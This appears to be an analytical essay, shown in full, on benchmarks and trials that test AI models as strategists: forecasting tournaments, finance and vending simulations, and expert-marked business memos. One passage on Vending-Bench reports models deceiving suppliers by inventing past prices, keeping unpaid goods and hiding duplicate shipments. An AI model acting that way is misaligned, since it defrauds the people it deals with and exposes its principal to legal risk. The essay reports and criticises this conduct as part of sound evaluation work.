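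Gemini probably did more than follow the rule. If it matched the rule's accuracy on pairs that mixed hardware with software, it must have got about 71% of the remaining pairs right to reach 79% overall. The tournament should have included a simple formula as a third competitor, because without one a victory over people can look more impressive than it is. Meehl compared clinicians with formulas for the same reason.

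Crowdfunding totals are also a narrow measure of strategic success. Every campaign closed by 29 November, so the predictions looked at most four weeks ahead. The total doesn't measure whether the company delivered its product, made a profit or survived a competitor's response. Csaszar and colleagues accept these limits, and point out that the result of an acquisition depends partly on how well the buyer runs the company afterwards, which has no equivalent in their test. In Ross School of Business' *Study Finds AI Outperformed Humans in a Strategic Foresight Tournament*, Csaszar compares the result with Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 but doesn't claim that AI has reached that point in strategy. Strategic foresight has no known human champion to test AI against, as chess had in Garry Kasparov.

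The result is most relevant to screening a long list of proposals. An investor with a thousand short proposals and time to read fifty would probably get a better selection from a good model than from a group of managers like those in the study.

### Adding people to the best model

Companies often plan to have a person review an AI's recommendations, hoping the two together will do better than either alone. Csaszar and colleagues tested a simple version of this by averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's. The combination scored 0.67, below Gemini's 0.74. No other pairing of a person with a model outperformed its stronger member either.

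Some arithmetic shows why. If two forecasters' scores are put on the same scale and averaged, the correlation of the average with the outcome is

*(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 × (1 + c))*,

where *r₁* and *r₂* are the forecasters' own correlations with the outcome and *c* is their correlation with each other. Putting 0.74 and 0.45 into the formula gives 0.67 if *c* is about 0.58. The investor would have improved on Gemini only if *c* had been below about 0.29. So a weaker adviser can help a stronger one, but only by knowing different things, and this investor had read the same summary as the model.

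In a real company, people often know different things. A manager may have met the founders, or may know that the firm's best engineer is about to leave. The tournament excluded such knowledge by design, so its result is no reason to ignore a manager who has it. The researchers also merged only finished rankings and did not let people and models discuss the projects. Discussion might have improved the results or made them worse.

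Adding more AI did little either. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together scored 0.77, but the improvement is small enough to be luck, and larger groups of models scored below Gemini alone. When the researchers ran each of four models ten times and combined the runs, three improved slightly, one got much worse, and the average change was about zero. If repeated runs have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, ten of them carry only as much independent information as 1.1 separate forecasters:

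*10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9) = 1.1*.

The weakness of the comparison with Gemini alone is that nobody knew beforehand that Gemini would perform best. A company choosing a model in October 2025 might well have picked one of Anthropic's. Averaging several models is slightly less accurate than using the best one, but it protects a buyer who can't tell which model is best.

### Why a good ranking can miss most of the value

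The managers' ranking was barely better than guessing, but their top five projects captured 85% of the available money, while the best investor's captured only 50%. This happened because two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 69% of all the money between them. Anyone with both in their top five captured at least 78%, and anyone who missed one could capture at most 66%. The managers put many mediocre projects in the wrong order, but those mistakes barely reduced the share their top five captured.

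This also means that the value-capture figures depend almost entirely on two projects. Someone who picked five of the 13 physical products at random would have included both about one time in eight. With only two hits, we can't tell whether the managers were good at spotting them or just lucky.

The opposite case is more worrying for an investor. Suppose nine of ten startups will return $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $9 million, and the tenth will return $100 million. A predictive tool ranks the first nine perfectly but puts the tenth last, because that startup resembles nothing in the tool's data. Only the nine pairs that include the tenth startup are wrong, so the tool gets 36 of 45 pairs right, or 80%, which is about as accurate as Gemini was. An investor who backs the tool's top three gets back 9 + 8 + 7 = $24 million.

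A second investor recognises the big success and puts the other nine in random order. She can expect to get 27 of the 45 pairs right, or 60%, but her top three will return $110 million on average (100 + 5 + 5). The tool would also have a higher rank correlation, at 0.45 against her average of 0.27. Someone choosing an adviser by either measure would choose the tool and earn less than a quarter of what her picks would return on average.

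Other common measures have a similar gap. In *DIALECTIC*, Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) built a language-model system that evaluates startups and tested it on past investment opportunities from five venture capital funds. The system matched the investors' precision, the share of chosen startups that succeeded. Precision doesn't reflect the successes a system turned down or how large the successes were, so a fund that picks only ten modest winners and rejects a far larger one still has perfect precision.

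### What happened when investors adopted predictive tools

Real investors appear to have run into this problem. In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli (2023) studied venture capital firms that adopted machine learning and similar tools to screen startups. These firms became better at choosing among startups that resembled earlier ones, but they also put more of their money into such startups and became less likely to back rare, major successes.

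According to HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, Bonelli measured how familiar a startup was by comparing its business description with those of startups that venture capitalists had funded earlier in the same industry. Among the familiar startups, the firms with predictive tools more often picked ones that survived and raised more money. But they backed fewer companies that later went public or obtained highly cited patents.

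Cautious firms might be more likely to buy such tools, in which case the tools wouldn't be the cause. To test this, Bonelli used the arrival of Amazon's cloud computing service, which made software and web companies cheaper to start. Investors in those industries then had more startups to screen, and so more reason to automate the screening. The effects also appeared in firms that this change pushed towards automation, which suggests that the tools caused them. This inference would fail if cheap computing changed investments in another way, for example by filling those industries with startups that imitated one another.

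The tools may not have been making errors. A tool that learns from past startups has little evidence about a company unlike any of them. If it helps an investor tell good from bad only among familiar companies, the investor has a sensible reason to fund more of those. This still does harm because returns are so unequal across startups, and the public may also lose an invention that nobody funded.

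ECGI's *Breaking network barriers in the era of data driven venture capitalists* reports that firms using predictive tools made more investments outside their existing networks. These tools may therefore help founders who lack the right contacts, even though they put founders with unusual ideas at a disadvantage.

It is unclear whether language models share the weakness Bonelli found. The tools in his study looked for numerical patterns in the records of past startups, while a language model can read a description of something new and reason about who might buy it. In the Kickstarter tournament, at least eleven models put both big successes in their top five. But a vacuum cleaner that raises $430,000 is a modest success, and it is a familiar kind of product. The tournament contained nothing like Airbnb, which many investors dismissed because they couldn't imagine travellers sleeping on air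 mattresses in strangers' living rooms.

### Disagreement as a clue

*Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024) tests whether successful startups typically divide opinion, as Airbnb did. It uses data from 67 venture competitions in which 1,054 judges scored 2,650 startups from 1 to 7. About half of the sample came from one contest in Arizona. Gius measured disagreement as the standard deviation of each startup's scores, using only startups with at least three judges, and looked up how the companies were doing in 2023.

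About 62% of the variation in scores came from the judges disagreeing about the same startup, and the other 38% came from differences between startups. Among startups with the same average score, those with 20% more disagreement raised about a third more funding on average and were about two percentage points more likely to reach $1 million in yearly revenue.

Felin cites this finding to support the view that valuable strategies are ones that others think are wrong. The full results support him only in part, because the judges' average score was a stronger predictor than their disagreement. An increase of one standard deviation in average score was associated with a rise of about nine percentage points in the chance of reaching $1 million in revenue, compared with about five points for an increase of one standard deviation in disagreement.

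Disagreement also helped predict success only for unusual startups. Gius measured how much each startup's description differed from the most similar other description in the sample. Among the less distinctive half, disagreement did not predict revenue or the chance of a sale or stock market listing. Disagreement about these startups probably reflects inattentive or confused judges more than real differences of opinion. It was still associated with more funding, perhaps because many venture capital firms invest whenever one partner is enthusiastic.

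The startups that divided judges were no more likely to go out of business, which suggests that the judges were not simply disagreeing about risky companies that would either succeed spectacularly or collapse. The study shows only a correlation, as Gius says, and it has outcomes for well under half of the startups. One of its measures of success is itself a forecast by the data company PitchBook of whether a startup will be sold or go public.

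Gius's result suggests a way to reduce the problem that Bonelli found. An investor could let a model rank the familiar proposals and send the unusual ones to several people who score them separately. Averaging their scores or asking them to agree would hide useful disagreement. Former founders would be worth including, since their scores differed most from those of the other judges.

A group of AI models might be a poor substitute for this panel. Most versions of GPT-5 ranked the Kickstarter projects in nearly the same order, with correlations as high as 0.97, so they would seldom disagree. Models from different companies disagreed more, but Csaszar and colleagues did not report whether projects that divided the models did better than their average rank implied.

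A tournament that tested models on rare successes would have to be much larger than theirs. If one startup in a hundred becomes a major success, about three in four groups of 30 will contain none, and finding twenty would take about 2,000 startups and years of waiting. Gius's competitions are on that scale and already have human scores. But they took place between 2011 and 2020, so a current model's training data may include which companies succeeded.

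## Simulated companies and crises

A simulated company shows the consequences of each decision immediately, so researchers don't have to wait years for results, and a model is less likely to know the outcome in advance. Researchers can also put any number of models in charge of the same company on the same starting day. The replayed Freeciv games had this advantage too.

However, researchers who use simulations have to assume that the program's rules resemble the world, as would users of Forethought's "game master". A model that learns a false rule can do well in the simulation and badly in a real company. Csaszar and colleagues object that simulations test performance against known payoffs rather than foresight about uncertain outcomes. This is slightly overstated, because often only the programmer knows the payoffs. But the player can only meet surprises that the rules allow.

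### Eleven years as finance chief

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian et al., 2026) tests models in EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which they manage a consumer lender's finances for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. Each month the model can either close the books (which produces accurate accounts), ask investors or lenders for money, or wait. It can also look things up to 20 times a month, for example by checking the cash balance or having staff project future cash.

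Raising money is slow and uncertain. The chance of success is a market rate multiplied by a factor for the company's condition. A successful request brings in 70 to 100% of the amount requested, and the cash arrives one to six months later. If the model requests $20 million when the market rate is 60% and the company's factor is 0.5, the chance of success is 30%, and the request brings in 0.3 × 0.85 × $20 million = $5.1 million on average. A finance chief who waits until the cash is nearly gone will probably bankrupt the company.

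If cash ever falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. Otherwise the score is

*5 × last year's revenue + remaining cash − $5,000 × number of look-ups*.

The simulated economy follows real historical data with the dates disguised, and conditions worsen after about three and a half years. Most of the bankruptcies came between months 40 and 60.

Han and colleagues tested three commercial models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and eight open models, ranging from large ones such as GLM-5 to the small Llama 3 8B. The researchers report that only 16% of runs survived. That equals 8 of 50 runs by ten of the models and seems to leave out Gemini, which survived half of its runs but apparently had only two. Five models, including GPT-5.4, went bankrupt in every run.

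The human baseline comes from only two finance professionals, both of whom survived the simulation. They raised an average of $207.1 million, against $92.4 million for the best model, Qwen3.5-9B. But the published averages and spreads imply that one professional raised about $304 million, half of it debt, while the other borrowed nothing and raised about $110 million, not much more than the model.

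Money raised is a poor measure of success, since a company can raise too much. The final scores are better evidence, and the people also did better on those, averaging $152.2 million against the model's $78.8 million. Excluding its one bankruptcy, the model averaged about $98 million, still well below the weaker professional's roughly $131 million. However, the two players may have had some knowledge of how the simulation worked, because the two experts who checked its accounts had the same 8 and 14 years of experience and may have been the same people.

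The professionals closed the books in 94% of months and asked for money only four or five times each, on average. They built a large cash reserve in the first 20 months, while conditions were good. Closing the books uses only the month's action, so a player who isn't raising money has little reason to skip it. GPT-5.4 waited in 99% of months. It gathered information at the start, reasoned from increasingly old figures, and then did nothing until the cash ran out.

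Qwen3.5-9B acted more like the professionals, although it has only 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It closed the books in 28% of months, kept asking for money and built a reserve of about $100 million. A model from the same family with 397 billion parameters never closed the books. It made an optimistic plan in the first month without checking the company's records, then ran forecast after forecast. The forecasting tool uses assumptions supplied by the model, so each forecast repeated the model's optimism. By the time it seriously tried to raise money, the cash was almost gone.

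This explains how the larger model lost, but not why training left the smaller one with better habits. Luck may also have played a part. The small model survived four of its five runs, and the large one survived one of five. If the two models were equally good and five of the ten runs survived, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in five.

### Four advisers who disagree

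*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEO-BENCH, a test in which a model decides how much capital to move between a company's business units. The model hears from four advisers, each with some private information. The finance chief worries about cash and debt, the technology chief about whether a unit can use more money, the operations chief about disruption, and the marketing chief about missing a chance to grow.

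In one scenario, a company has enough cash for 8.2 months and a unit in a fast-growing market. The marketing chief wants to move 20 to 25% of the company's capital. The finance chief warns that a large shift could lead lenders to review the company's loans, and the technology chief says the unit can't absorb more than 6 percentage points until it has better infrastructure. Claude 3.5 Haiku largely adopted the marketing chief's view, moving 21%, and scored 54. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85.

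In a second scenario, a company has been expanding a unit when a shock shrinks that unit's market by 35%. Claude 3.5 Haiku treated the earlier expansion as a commitment, so it moved only 3% and scored 35. Qwen-Plus moved 22% and scored 88.

Across all 65 runs, the most common failure was excessive caution, which occurred 21 times. Models sent money to the wrong units 13 times, contradicted the company's earlier course 10 times, and broke a hard rule, such as a limit on a unit's share, 5 times. They were therefore much better at writing plans that obeyed the rules than at judging how bold to be.

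Timidity here means moving less money than the researchers thought right. Fixed rules score each plan against the kinds of plan the researchers considered acceptable. No human executives took the test for comparison. In the first scenario, two models moved 6% and 7% and scored only 61 and 68. Given the technology chief's warning, those plans don't look obviously worse than moving 12%.

Dai and colleagues cite a McKinsey study of 1,600 firms as evidence for the value of boldness. The firms that moved more capital between units created more value. But firms with good new opportunities have more reason to move capital, so the study doesn't show that boldness caused the extra value.

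CEO-BENCH can't show the limits of the best systems because it tested five small or older models, once each, on 13 scenarios. The same model also played all four advisers and then made the decision in a single pass, so no one objected when an adviser's warning was ignored.

### A battery company with two products

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, found that some models did better than people at Back Bay Battery, a common business school exercise in which the player runs a battery maker for eight years. An established battery brings in about 80% of revenue at first and a new technology brings in the rest. Around year four, foreign competition hits the old product. The new technology can grow very quickly, but only after several years of steady research spending.

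Each year the program gives the model all the figures a student could see, and the model replies with 14 numbers covering sales forecasts, prices and research budgets. The game ends early if a player sells less than half of their forecast in any year or loses money three years in a row.

Many models' training data included material about this exercise. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers, after which none of the six could give useful advice. A model could still recognise the general pattern of an old product giving way to a new one. Allen and McDonald count that as a fair use of knowledge, which seems right, since a human strategist would use it too.

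The study compared 34 models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. OpenAI's o3-mini came first, and it and several other models from around early 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, beat the students' average. GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released later and stronger on most other tests, scored below that average. The students were taking a course on this kind of technological change, which gave them some help, though they did the exercise at home in an hour or two.

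The newer models tended to make high profits from the old battery and neglect the new technology. Whether that is bad strategy depends on the score, which was

*(profit + revenue + final-year revenue from the new technology) / 3*,

with each part rescaled so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1. A run with the highest profit of all and the lowest figures on the other two measures would score 0.33, less than a run that was halfway up the scale on everything. An owner who needed cash within eight years might prefer the first run. One who planned to stay in business would have good reason to worry about it.

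Nobody told the players which of these results to maximise. When Allen and McDonald asked them to earn revenue from the new technology while keeping existing markets profitable, GPT-5 improved slightly. Models like o3-mini did much worse because they spent so heavily on the new product that their losses ended the game early. In a version where the game couldn't end early, GPT-5.2 came first, the other recent models still neglected the new technology, and o3-mini fell back. Part of o3-mini's original success had come from pricing cautiously enough to avoid being fired, which is a real skill but not the one the exercise is best known for testing.

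### Vending machines and real shops

Current models do well when the goal is explicit. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. The model must find suppliers, bargain by email, set prices and handle refunds, while some suppliers try to cheat it. It is told that only its final bank balance counts. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. The published results show progress between models, but they include no human players, so we can't tell whether a competent shopkeeper would do better.

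Some of the profit may also come from conduct that no client would want. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented past prices to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. A real company could face legal action for this, but the final bank balance includes no penalty for dishonesty itself.

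Andon Labs also tests models with real money. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from three companies each started five online businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a web browser and no human help. The businesses launched on 30 November 2026, and all 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
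|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won a 77-hour trial in which AI ran 15 real businesses. It did so by spending little and selling nothing. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' view that the model had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs attributed this more to pessimism than to data, but the pessimism was correct, because leaving the initial $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. Few people could make a new business profitable in 77 hours either. Better evidence about strategic judgment would require a longer trial, preferably with human founders under the same rules.

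A longer trial has also gone badly. Andon Labs gave an AI manager called Luna, which runs on Claude models, $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco and make it profitable. After four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. It had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy.

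New shops often lose money at first, and the rent is $7,500 a month, so the loss by itself isn't strong evidence of bad judgment. The forgotten policy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on local demand for candles and greeting cards.

Nobody can rerun the shop's first four months with another manager, a limitation of real trials that simulations were supposed to remove. But in a simulation, a model may notice that nothing is real and act differently. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes a compromise from Andon Labs, which copies the state of a real business into a simulation and continues from there. Several models can then face the same situation with the same history. The simulation still needs invented rules for what customers and staff do next.

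### Why the results disagree

Longer tasks give a model more chances to make a fatal mistake. A model with a 1% chance of such a mistake in each round would survive the battery company's eight yearly rounds 92% of the time, but 132 monthly rounds only 27% of the time. In EnterpriseArena, however, one downturn caused most of the bankruptcies, so the risk was not the same in every round. Length also can't be the whole explanation, because current models get through thousands of messages in the vending simulation without going bankrupt.

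Hidden information probably matters more. The battery program gives the model every figure each year, but in EnterpriseArena the accurate accounts don't exist until the model closes the books, so it has to detect that information is missing. Luna's failure was similar, because the attendance policy was in its records and it didn't check them. This fits Jessica Hullman's point that models are poor at detecting what they haven't been told. That is a serious weakness in an adviser, since clients will rarely provide everything relevant.

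The models also differ in age. GPT-5.4 went bankrupt in every EnterpriseArena run, while the slightly newer GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524 in the vending simulation. Because both the model and the task changed, it is unclear which caused the difference. Newer models are not reliably better, as the battery results showed, and Claude Opus 5.5 earned less in the vending simulation than Claude Opus 5.

The effect of stating the goal is clearer, because Allen and McDonald changed only the instructions in the simulation. The ranking of the models changed a good deal when they did. A client who asks an AI adviser for "a good strategy" therefore hasn't said what counts as good, and different models seem to apply different criteria.

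Similar experiments could separate the other causes. For example, Han and colleagues could give the models free, accurate accounts every month. If GPT-5.4's company then survived, the model's main problem would be failing to check its finances. If the model still waited to act until the cash ran out, better information would not be enough.

### Crises between states

A simulation's rules are hardest to write for an international crisis. A programmer simulating a lender can use repayment records from thousands of borrowers, but there is no comparable set of records for naval blockades between nuclear powers.

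Suppose a model advises a president on whether to stop a rival's ship. Letting it through is worth 0, making the rival back down is worth 10, and war is worth −20. If the simulated rival backs down 70% of the time and otherwise goes to war, stopping the ship is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 on average. If the rival backs down 60% of the time, it is worth −2. A difference of ten percentage points therefore reverses the advice, and an estimate from even 30 closely comparable crises would have a standard error of more than eight points. The value assigned to war is just as debatable.

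A crisis game can still show how a model tends to act, such as whether it threatens force sooner than experienced officials in the same scenario. If the model and the officials choose differently, the game's score can't settle which choice is better, because the score depends on how the designers expected the rival to behave.

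## Written advice marked by experts

Experts on a problem can read written advice and judge it, as a senior consultant reviews a junior colleague's memo. This method requires no assumptions about how a rival would behave, and it lets experts assess the framing and reasoning as well as the forecasts. In a large test from 2026, experts marked AI advice on business decisions far below advice written by people. Two years earlier, investors had preferred a much weaker model's business plans to those of entrepreneurs. The results differ largely because of whom the models competed against and how the markers judged the work.

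### The EuroExec test

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 413 business problems. The researchers, who work at the company Sovrano AI, recruited 47 people with professional experience in finance, marketing, product management or general business in Europe to write problems based on cases from their own work. A typical problem is about 200 words long, states a goal, and depends on something specific to a European market, such as the works council's role in a German personnel decision.

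In one problem, a German grocery chain with €12 billion in revenue wants to raise its profit margin from 6% to 7% and its revenue by 20% within five years. Its debt is 3.5 times its yearly operating earnings and must not exceed 4 times. The chain can open 300 stores in northern Italy, form a joint venture with an Italian supermarket, or invest mainly in its German stores while trying out 40 leased shops in Italy. The answer must be a one-page memo recommending one of these options.

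The models received only the text of each problem, with no web search, files or chance to ask questions. Two experts marked each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored it from 1 to 5 on a common rubric covering subject knowledge, fit with local rules, reasoning, communication and practicality. They also checked it against a list of 5 to 10 requirements written by the problem's author, and ranked all the answers by preference. Marking the six answers to one problem took about five hours, and the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours.

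An answer counted as solving a problem if it averaged at least 3 on the rubric and met at least 60% of the checklist. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the problems, and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%. The other four models solved between 18.4% and 34.1%.

For 33 of the problems, the authors also wrote what they considered an ideal answer, and two other experts marked it blind alongside the models' answers. These human answers had a solve rate of 92.4%. Fable 5's solve rate was 56.9% on a different set of problems, and the gap is wider when both are compared on the same 33.

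| Writer, on the same 33 problems | Solved | Rubric score | Checklist met | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem's author | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% | 74% |
| Fable 5 | 39.4% | 4.04 | 54.8% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 3.80 | 51.0% | 6% |
| Mistral Large | 13.6% | 3.05 | 36.9% | 1.5% |

### Where the gap comes from

The human answers beat Fable 5's by only 0.29 points on the rubric, but by 40 percentage points on the checklist. Fable 5's average rubric score was well above the pass mark of 3, so it must have failed mostly on the checklist. The test's design gave the human answers two advantages on the checklist.

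One reason for the gap may be that the same person wrote the checklist and the human answer. The checklist for the grocery problem requires a comparison of labour costs with and without the move into Italy. An author who thinks this comparison essential will include it in the answer, but another expert who saw only the problem might not. Arnal and colleagues could have tested this by asking a second expert to answer without seeing the checklist. If that expert also met 95% of it, the gap would reflect professional skill, but if they met 60%, much of the gap would come from knowing what the author had in mind.

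The other advantage is that authors had to keep rewriting the problem, the checklist or both until Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, met no more than 60% of the checklist's requirements on average. Haiku answered each draft five times, and a Google model checked the answers against the checklist. This took about 30 attempts per problem. An answer later needed the same 60% to count as a solution, so the process removed most of the problems that Haiku could have solved. In the final set, Haiku met between 50 and 60% of the checklist on 176 of the 413 problems, which suggests that many authors stopped as soon as they got under the limit.

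This kind of selection can make equally able solvers score differently. Suppose a person and a model each solve 70 out of 100 problems, and whether one solves a problem is unrelated to whether the other does. If a researcher removes the 70 that the model solved, the person will solve about 21 of the remaining 30, still 70%, while the model solves none. The effect on Fable 5 must be smaller, because it is a different and much stronger model than Haiku. But the two models probably miss some of the same things, and nobody removed the problems that human experts found hard.

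The preference rankings are less open to both objections, because an expert could prefer an answer that missed several requirements. The human answers came first in 49 of 66 rankings, which is the best evidence in the study that experts thought them better. This evidence is imperfect because the experts who ranked the answers had the checklist too. They may also have recognised from the style which answer a person had written, even though the marking was blind.

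The lack of tools probably hurt the models less than one might expect. Web search would help most with local rules, but that was one of the models' better categories, and they did worst on reasoning.

One model's memo on the grocery chain shows what the experts objected to. It correctly calculates that the chain can borrow only another €360 million, and so rejects the 300 Italian stores, which would cost €1.45 billion. It then recommends investing in the German stores without giving the cost. A real board could have asked for that figure and would probably have got it in seconds, but an adviser that had just shown that money was tight should have included it.

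The experts in the study may also not represent the best human strategists. Arnal and colleagues based the experts' pay on salaries for early-career professionals, so the people who wrote and marked the "executive" problems may not have been executives themselves.

### How far the experts agreed

The experts agreed only weakly with one another. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of answers that two experts ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random marking. It was 0.34 for the preference rankings, 0.35 for the rubric and 0.43 for the checklist. Without ties, a tau of 0.34 means two experts ranked 67% of pairs in the same order and 33% in opposite orders.

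The two experts who marked the grocery memo disagreed about its quality. One gave it 5 for subject knowledge, practicality and communication, 4 for local fit and 2 for reasoning, an average of 4.2. The other's marks averaged 1.8. But their checklist scores were almost the same, at 2 and 1.5 out of 8. Experts can evidently agree on whether a memo contains a particular calculation but disagree on whether the memo is good.

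Random disagreement between markers can't explain the lead of the human answers, because noise in the marks would tend to shrink a real lead and largely averages out over 413 problems. The order of the models hardly changed when the researchers used only the ten harshest or the ten most lenient markers. The disagreement matters more to a company with one memo and one reviewer, since a different reviewer might well reach the opposite verdict.

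### When investors preferred the AI's plans

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) reports a much better result for AI, using GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than those in EuroExec. The study used ten business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European accelerator, which gives startups money and mentoring. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. GPT-3.5 read each entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote the rest of the plan, covering the solution, the market and how to reach customers.

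The researchers then recruited 250 people with investing experience. Each evaluated ten plans, seeing either the entrepreneur's or the AI's version of each without being told which it was. The AI's versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, and the investors were five percentage points more likely to recommend accepting them. The researchers had corrected the entrepreneurs' language mistakes, so better spelling doesn't explain the difference.

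GPT-3.5's versions scored 0.29 standard deviations above the plans that the accelerator had rejected and about the same as those it had accepted, so the AI's whole advantage came from beating weaker applicants. EuroExec's models, by contrast, were compared with people who knew the case first-hand and were trying to write an ideal answer.

The entrepreneur had already found and described a problem, which also helped the model with framing. The investors had no list of specific requirements for each plan, so a plan could score well by being plausible throughout. With 2,500 evaluations, the scores for the ten plans are precise, but ten is a small sample for generalising about entrepreneurs.

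### Choosing between research proposals

Advisers have to recognise good options as well as write convincingly about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the ability to recognise good proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Judging these proposals resembles strategic judgment in that a researcher may spend months on a project before finding out whether it was worth doing.

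Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the test, a model sees two proposals and has to say which one a researcher preferred.

Baig and colleagues found that the researchers preferred the same proposal in 53% of comparisons before the discussions and 49% afterwards, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. The test therefore uses only confident judgments made after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, on which estimated human accuracy is 77%.

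Fable 5 got 60% of the 92 pairs right, and every other model scored within the range that chance could explain. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even Fable 5's result is only weak evidence of skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on such tests therefore does not seem to guarantee choosing research projects well.

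The comparison with people is not quite even, because only the researchers had discussed the proposals. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and a commenter pointed out that the models had no web search.

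Many of Fable 5's mistakes came from the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question. It got 69% right on the other 74 pairs, but only about 4 of these 18 if its overall 60% comes from the same setup. On the same-question pairs, models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they, like the researchers, had been told to judge the research itself and not how well it answered the question. The models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues removed the question.

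A model with this habit could be a problem for a board that asks the wrong question. If the board's main problem is a shrinking market but it asks how to replace its chief executive, the model may recommend a neat succession plan over a proposal that deals with the market.

### Models as markers

Few organisations can afford 4,000 hours of expert marking every time a new model comes out. So developers often use a model judge, a language model that marks other models' answers in place of a human expert. Arnal and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro as a judge to apply EuroExec's rubric, checklist and ranking to all 413 problems.

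| Model | Rubric: experts | Rubric: model judge | Checklist: experts | Checklist: model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did but exaggerated the differences between them. Its rubric scores for the best and worst models were 1.82 points apart, compared with 1.10 for the experts. On the checklist, it gave every model a lower score than the experts did, by less than a point for Fable 5 and by more than ten points for Mistral Large. Someone who used the judge to decide which answers passed would fail the weaker models' answers too often.

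The judge also agreed with individual experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other, with a tau of 0.47 to 0.51. Tau depends only on the order of the answers, and stretching a scale doesn't change that order, although it may break some ties. This is a reason to doubt Arnal and colleagues' explanation that the result is an artefact of the judge's more extreme scores.

A simpler explanation is that the judge's marks are less noisy. If each expert's marks correlate at 0.6 with the view the experts share, and the rest is individual error, then two experts' marks will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A judge that reproduced the shared view exactly would correlate at 0.6 with each expert. A model judge may therefore be a better guide to what experts think on average than any one expert is, but it would also repeat every mistake they share.

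Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim found something similar when GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a startup competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' average, while individual investors' agreement with each other was only 0.25. Part of that difference arises because an average is less noisy than a single opinion. If investors agree at 0.25, one investor's expected correlation with the average of four others is

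*(√4 × 0.25) / √(1 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.38*.

GPT-3.5 still did better than that, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

A model can mark EuroExec well, although most models do no better than chance on TASTE. A tau of 0.5 means that the judge and an expert put about 75% of pairs in the same order. But EuroExec's answers came from models of very different ability, and the judge had a checklist. In TASTE, a single model wrote all the proposals. Telling a strong model's memo from a weak one's is easier than telling which of two competent proposals is worth a year's work. Model judges may therefore be good enough to compare AI advisers but not to choose a strategy.

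Model judges can also be inconsistent. Swapping the order of two proposals in TASTE changed the judges' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which takes little extra work, and anyone using a model judge should do the same.

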